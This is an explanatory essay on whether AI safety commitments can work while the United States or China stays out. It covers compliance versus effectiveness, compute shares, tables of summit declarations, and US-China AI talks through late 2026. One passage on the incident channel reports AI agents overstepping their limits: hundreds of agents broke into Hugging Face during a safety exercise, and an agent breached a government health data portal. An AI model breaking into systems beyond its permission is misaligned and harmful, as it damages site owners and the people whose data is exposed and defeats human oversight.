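# Whether AI safety commitments can be effective when major powers do not all take part

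## What counts as an effective AI safety commitment?

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles for the military use of AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in the technology, did not sign, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

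The declaration is an AI safety commitment, which is a stated promise by governments or companies to limit AI, test it or report on it. The commitments that bear on the gravest risks concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Those risks include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. These risks cross borders, so a state that keeps all its promises can still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. People disagree about whether such promises can do much good while the United States, China or both stay out, partly because they use "effective" to mean several different things.

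### Four kinds of promise

The A Coruña text is a political declaration, in which governments state what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty. A signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment and complaints from the others. Governments are still careful about signing. Around 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The A Coruña text was the first in the series that neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies, so the extra detail does not fully explain the lost signatures. A few states endorsed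 the text later, and the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds set in advance. A company that breaks such a pledge is accountable to its customers, its staff and the press. Inspectors have no right to enter its premises, and the company can rewrite its framework.

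Domestic law has more force inside the territory it covers. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine whether or not the developer agreed to the rule.

A binding treaty creates legal duties only for states that consent to it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A member can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

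The legal form of a commitment determines only what can happen after a breach, so ranking commitments by form alone is not enough. A company's pledge can be far more demanding than a treaty that binds its members to almost nothing.

### Participation, depth, compliance and effectiveness

Participation is the set of states or companies that have joined, and it is the easiest to measure. Depth is how far the commitment requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. This idea of depth comes from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Compliance means that members do what they promised. Effectiveness is how much the commitment reduces the danger compared with what would have happened without it.

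A treaty can have complete participation and perfect compliance without reducing any danger. Suppose that every AI developer in the world already spends three weeks testing each new model for dangerous knowledge of biology before releasing it. All states then sign a treaty that requires two weeks of testing, and inspectors visit every developer and find no violations. No model is tested for longer than before, so the danger is unchanged.

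If the treaty instead required eight weeks of testing and only half the states joined, their developers might find eight weeks too long and stop at five. They would all be in breach, but every model they released would have had two more weeks of testing than before. If testers found any problems in those extra weeks, this treaty would have done more good than the one every state joined and obeyed.

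Some past commitments were met but changed little, while others were missed but still helped. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that for most of their history the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, and the quotas changed almost nothing. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* describes a similar problem with Russia's promise under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The protocol measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had made huge reductions before it took any action to meet its target. Los Angeles, by contrast, tried for decades to meet federal air-quality standards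 and failed, but the number of days on which its ozone exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999. Raustiala gives the Clean Air Act some of the credit.

Downs and his co-authors explain why good compliance figures are so often poor evidence that a treaty works. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. The two orchestras make about equally few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But she has not checked whether her own orchestra switched to easier pieces. States also choose their commitments, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaty required little change.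 The same suspicion applies with more force to company pledges, because companies usually write the pledges themselves.

Deeper commitments are also harder to enforce. A state gains little by breaking a promise that requires little of it, so such a promise needs little enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending their agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point applies to AI as well. A record of states keeping shallow promises is poor evidence that they would keep a promise to hold back a valuable AI model.

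### Compared with what?

Judging whether a commitment is effective means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Otherwise, we would credit the commitment for things its members would have done anyway, and blame it for dangers that would have grown faster without it.

Sometimes a rule changes, and analysts can compare behavior with and without it. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. Most drivers had evidently been following habit and road conditions more than the law, but the limit had mattered for a few. Raustiala calls such natural experiments rare and wonderful. Usually an analyst has to guess what would have happened without the commitment. Downs and colleagues suggest starting from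 the state of affairs when the parties signed, or from the trend in the years before. Neither baseline is very reliable for AI, because both the models and the developers' safety practices can change within months.

A commitment's effect is much harder to detect when the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a certain AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, and a commitment cuts the chance to 1%. Halving the risk would be an excellent result, but the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to about 90%, so such a decade would barely help to show whether the commitment works. It would take nearly 300 years without a catastrophe for that record to be twenty times as likely with the commitment as without it. A catastrophe in year six also wouldn't show that the commitment had failed to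 reduce the risk, because a 1% chance each year would remain.

So analysts rely on what they can observe, such as whether developers test for longer, guard their models better or delay a release. Raustiala defines effectiveness as observable, desired change in behaviour, because the causes of a large problem are usually too hard to separate. This approach is sensible for many treaties, but it is incomplete for frontier AI, because every member of an agreement may behave better while the danger comes from a state or company that has not joined.

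Outsiders can weaken a commitment by free riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others provide without contributing to it. They can also weaken it through leakage, in which risky activity moves from members to outsiders because the members restrain themselves. This may have happened in Montana, where most of the new fast drivers came from other states. A related difficulty is fragmentation, in which one subject is split among several agreements or bodies with different members and rules. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the choice facing governments at A Coruña a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to be the only ones limited.

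### Why the United States and China

How much a country's absence from an AI safety commitment matters depends on its share of frontier AI development. A commitment with 190 members and two absentees could still miss most of that development if it takes place in the two absent countries.

Two kinds of figures show where serious AI development happens. The first is the count of notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". The second is Epoch's estimates of who has the specialised chips that developers need to train and run large models. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* traces the chips to countries through customs records and domestic production, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts them by owner,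 and an older dataset covers large clusters of chips by location.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| AI computing power by country where it ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Performance of large AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |

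Other countries produced far fewer notable models in 2025 than the United States and China. South Korea produced five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

The Chinese share of computing power is the least certain figure here. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Smuggling is one reason for doubt, since Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022). The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch's ownership figure excludes smuggled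 chips, and including them would raise the Chinese share from 5% to roughly 8%.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so the location of chips is only a rough guide to who uses them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it.

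None of these corrections changes the order. The United States has at least five times China's computing power on every measure in the table, so its absence would do more harm to any agreement about large-scale training. China matters more than its share of chips would suggest, because its developers released six times as many notable models as those of the next country. Both governments can also give orders directly to the companies on their own soil, which no foreign coalition can do. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the brakes are in the hands of a few companies and "the few governments that host them". All 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, which promises greater cooperation on AI, but their full participation did not give the other 191 the power to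 slow AI development.

### What the other powers hold

Several other states and the EU control things that American or Chinese developers need. The EU has a rich market of about 450 million people, and developers must meet EU rules to sell there. The United Kingdom has a smaller market, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

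Others are further up the supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although it began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. The technology analyst Jameel Rogers writes in *US export controls boost innovation in China* that the advanced memory for those chips comes from South Korean and American firms. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. It does not ship its most advanced machines to China but still sells some older types there, the investment commentator Shayne Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Japan makes other essential chip-making equipment and materials. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that American and allied controls on such equipment are why Huawei and other Chinese firms cannot produce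 AI chips at scale.

The Gulf states mainly contribute capital. When war in Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in the spring of 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the expansion of computing power.

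## Which major powers have joined which commitments?

Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments issued at least a dozen joint texts on the safe use of AI. The table below shows which of them each of six powers joined. It includes the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom because of the companies, chips and markets they control, India mainly because of its market, and Russia because of its armed forces. The table also includes one recorded vote in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat.

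| Date | Text | What those who join promise | Binding? | US | China | EU | UK | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit, The Hague | To use military AI responsibly | No | Yes | Yes | Members | Yes | ? | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | To cooperate on understanding frontier AI risks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
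| Nov 2023 | US-led political declaration on military AI | Legal review, testing, means of switching systems off | No | Yes | No | Members | Yes | No | No |
| Dec 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Nothing; it requests a report on states' views | No | For | Abstained | Members for | For | Against | Against |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | To support safety institutes and joint research | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
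| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | To agree on shared risk thresholds | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Yes, once ratified | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for action, military AI summit, Seoul | More detailed principles, including human control of nuclear decisions | No | Yes | No | Members | Yes | No | No |
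| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | To pursue open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI summit declaration, A Coruña | 20 principles on command, testing and training | No | No | No | Members | Yes | ? | No |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | To pursue secure, trustworthy and widely shared AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | To press for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN institution | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
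| Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Common evaluation, incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | No | No | No | Members | No | No | No |

"Members" means at least some EU states joined but the EU itself did not. A question mark means India's position is uncertain. The last two rows show who signed at launch.

A country that has not joined a commitment has not necessarily refused to. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first military summit, and China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention. By contrast, the US vice-president attended the 2025 Paris summit and the Treasury Secretary took part in the 2026 Paris meeting, but the United States signed neither text.

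### The civilian summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The words "as appropriate" leave each government free to decide whether to act.

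At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which records their support for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). These countries included India, which had not signed the declaration.

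At the Seoul summit, ministers promised more than leaders had. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ministers committed to agreeing on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to making their risk-management rules compatible. China signed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers'. The statement from the next summit, in Paris nine months later, contained no agreed thresholds.

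Counts of the Paris signatories vary, partly because the list mixes countries with other bodies. Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, a copy from the French president's press service, lists 73 signatories. The first 58 are countries, ending with the Vatican, and the others include UN bodies, the European Commission, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58 countries, including China, India and France but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The signatories called for a global dialogue on AI governance and wider access to the technology, and warned against market concentration. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian AI, as did the texts of earlier summits.

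In February 2026, India got all six powers to endorse one text, the New Delhi Declaration. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and the EU among the endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as a whole as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

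### Military AI

The three summits on military AI can be compared more closely because they covered the same subject with increasingly specific texts. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use military AI responsibly. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", which included a line on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

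The Reuters report in The Straits Times says China endorsed neither of the earlier texts. This appears to be wrong about The Hague, where China endorsed the call to action.

The A Coruña principles cover human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and operator training. Signatories also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", a wide exception for any army that prefers not to share. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands signed without having to give up any weapons. So did Ukraine, which was at war and had more reason than most to avoid limits on its weapons.

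The United States has also had its own political declaration on military AI since November 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom and most EU members, but not China, India or Russia. Endorsers promise to review military AI for legality, test it, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so the declaration required less change from the United States than from states without such rules.

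### UN votes and a binding convention

The UN General Assembly often adopts resolutions on AI by consensus, as it did with the first American-led one in March 2024. Governments have most often insisted on a vote when resolutions concerned military AI. A yes vote commits a state to very little, but it puts the state's position on record.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU's members voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. A year later only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader resolution on military AI. In a November 2025 committee vote, the United States and Russia both opposed that year's Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In February 2026, 117 states approved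 the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

The only binding treaty in the table is the convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. Signing signals an intention, but the duties begin only after ratification. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year after it opened, it had none. The United States has still not ratified it.

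The convention also requires less than its legal form suggests. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It was written to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a developer could comply with it without changing how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons.

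### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checks on whether states and companies keep to the rules) and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

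The launch list has 22 names. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted them as 21 countries and the European Commission. There are only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing, and so were India and Russia. It also noted that the statement creates no agency and defines no thresholds.

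By late November, the list of signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Reports differ on whether France has now signed.

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, in person and by video, that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first six countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta and China did not sign. Nor did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The British and Japanese governments were also represented but were not among the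 first six signatories.

The Paris Call's commitments are more specific than those of any earlier civilian text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the terms. Developers promise to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, build in ways to interrupt their operation and strengthen their own internal oversight. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, and signatories will put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. The call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

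This list also grew quickly. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers before the UN's summit in Barbados on 23 November. At the summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### Bridgetown

Secretary-General António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted the Barbados meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Gill said beforehand that a senior diplomat would represent the United States and that Chinese experts were expected, along with ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives and the heads of AI safety institutes. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video. The UN expected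 about 150 participants in one preview and more than 250 in another. The agenda did not include military uses of AI.

The governments at the Barbados summit adopted no agreement, and the organisers had not planned to negotiate one. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that the aim was to make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Guterres and Mottley issued their own call instead. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". Under the proposal, independent evaluators would examine advanced models and countries would report serious incidents across borders. Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation.

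Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls the closing declaration a political appeal without firm financial pledges. Guterres hopes for about three billion dollars in initial pledges to a fund that would help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States sent a diplomat to Bridgetown, but nobody had to sign anything there, so its attendance is little evidence of whether it would accept the framework.

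### Does participation fall as depth rises?

If major powers are less willing to join commitments that require more real change, we would expect both the United States and China to have joined the vaguest commitments and neither to have joined the most specific ones.

The table roughly fits this pattern. Of the twelve texts other than the UN vote, both countries joined three: the Hague call to action, the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration. All three are general statements of principle or intent. Neither country joined A Coruña, the Call for Control or the Paris Call, which are among the most specific of the non-binding texts. Only one of the two countries, usually the United States, joined each of the other six.

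The best single comparison is from February 2026, when the United States and China both stayed out of the A Coruña declaration on the 5th and both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on the 21st. Neither country changed its government in those sixteen days, and relations between them cannot have changed much. But the first text was about weapons and the second was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so the two countries' choices could be explained by the subject of each text as well as by the depth of its commitments.

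Several cases do not fit:

- The Seoul ministers promised more than the Seoul leaders had the day before, yet their text had more than twice as many signatories. The leaders' session was a small gathering, so its short list reflects the invitations more than anyone's reluctance.
- The United States and the United Kingdom both refused the Paris statement of 2025, which would have required very little of them.
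- Three of the six powers signed the only binding treaty in the table. Its exemptions and the lack of ratifications make this less surprising.
- The Call for Control gained 12 states in two months with no reported change to its demands.

The Call for Control also shows why depth is hard to score. Most of its demands fall on companies that train frontier models and on the governments that would have to regulate them. Kenya, Iceland and Moldova have no such companies, so supporting mandatory testing requires almost nothing of them, while it would be a serious undertaking for the United States. A single depth score for the whole text would hide this difference, and the governments that have not signed are the ones with the most to do.

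Twelve texts are too few to settle whether more specific commitments attract fewer major powers. Across the three military summits, both leading powers joined the first text, one joined the second and neither joined the third, as the texts became more specific. If specificity had no effect and the three results had come in random order, this order would still have occurred one time in six. Because the texts became more specific over time, the figures also fit the simpler explanation that governments were becoming less willing to sign anything on military AI.

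The texts are not independent, because the same few governments decide whether to join each one. Hosts also know roughly who will sign before they finish drafting. The table therefore cannot show whether all six powers joined India's text because it was shallow, or whether India kept it shallow so that all six would join.

### New governments and new texts

The United States joined all seven of the texts in the table that date from President Biden's term, but it has joined only one of five under President Trump. The January 2025 inauguration separates its decisions more clearly than any measure of the texts' depth.

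The Paris statement came three weeks after that inauguration. The change of government seems to be the best explanation for the US refusal to sign, since the statement required no more of its signatories than the Bletchley text, which the Biden administration had accepted. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons called the precise reasons unclear but noted that parts of the text ran against the new administration's direction. The wording had moved away from safety since Bletchley, but a Biden administration would probably have liked more of it.

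The votes on autonomous weapons show the same pattern. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 one. The wording changed somewhat each year, but all three were non-binding calls for more work on the same problem.

The missing American signature at A Coruña is harder to explain. Between Seoul and A Coruña the United States changed its president and the organisers wrote a more specific text, and either change could explain it. The Call for Control and the Paris Call have no earlier versions that a different American government accepted or refused. The current administration's general attitude is fairly clear, though. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that two days after the launch of the Call for Control, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council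 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A proposal for a new UN institution would have been hard for this administration to accept even if the rest of the text had been vaguer.

Britain's own change of government, from Conservative to Labour in July 2024, does not explain its refusal in Paris, because the Labour government had signed the Council of Europe convention and backed the Seoul blueprint five months earlier. Its spokesperson said the Paris text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. By this account, Britain stayed out because the text was too shallow, the opposite of what the depth theory predicts. But Britain endorsed the equally undemanding New Delhi Declaration a year later, so this was probably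 not its only reason.

China endorsed the military text of 2023 but not that of 2024, and a change of government cannot explain the difference because its leadership stayed the same. The 2024 text was more detailed, and its line on human control of nuclear weapons is an obvious possible reason. That principle alone is unlikely to have kept China out, however, because two months after the Seoul summit Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

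## What have the United States and China agreed with each other, and why not more?

American and Chinese leaders have announced four nonbinding understandings about AI since late 2024, including Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons. Each government writes its own account of the leaders' meetings, so the best test of what they agreed is whether a promise appears in both accounts.

| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Only from the American side | Only from the Chinese side |
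|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | | |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI | |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety risks |

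### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima during the 2024 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to both governments' summaries of the meeting, they affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government explained what human control would require or how anyone could check it. A president could keep this commitment and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an incoming attack.

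The statement required little of the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep humans involved in such decisions. The gain was that China now said the same. Biden left office two months later. His government had held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent was the first to say that the two sides had agreed to an AI dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or agenda for the talks.

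Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements did not affirm two claims the White House made that month: that the leaders had agreed Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon, and that they shared the goal of a North Korea without nuclear weapons. Four months later, China published a softer statement on Iran, saying that it should honor its own commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. So a claim made by only one government may be premature or exaggerated without being invented.

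China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI talks began in September alongside trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Both men were also in charge of trade, so a collapse of the trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, could easily end the AI talks too.

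Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The lists nearly match on AI. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. It schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". The American list, in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same two items, but sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

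The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China has not confirmed this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". China's own list kept the words "artificial intelligence".

The two militaries also planned to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would help them communicate if an AI system caused an incident between their forces, though it is not specifically about AI.

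### What the incident channel needs

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. An investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

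The governments have a recent reason to want one. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that if such agents got into a Chinese power grid, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

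VOA, the US government's broadcaster, asked several specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents to them. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to judge which incidents meet it.

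Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

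*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, similarly called for agreement on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should follow if one side fails to report. The response to a failure to report would be the hardest to settle. A government that reports an escaped model admits a failure and may reveal what its companies can do, so it will be tempted to call the event minor.

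In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details still had to be settled nine days later. It is unclear whether the channel has worked since then, or whether anyone has tried to use it.

It is also unclear whether the governments held the promised November exchange. UDN reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November, but that does not show it took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. That discussion might satisfy the wording of the September lists, but it would be a poor substitute for a working session between officials who know how to test models.

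### Shenzhen and the military claim

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The Chinese account is much more general. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September, when nobody announced a military agreement.

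Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in the same interview, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published by AsiaOne. He said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI must not act autonomously in major military actions, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

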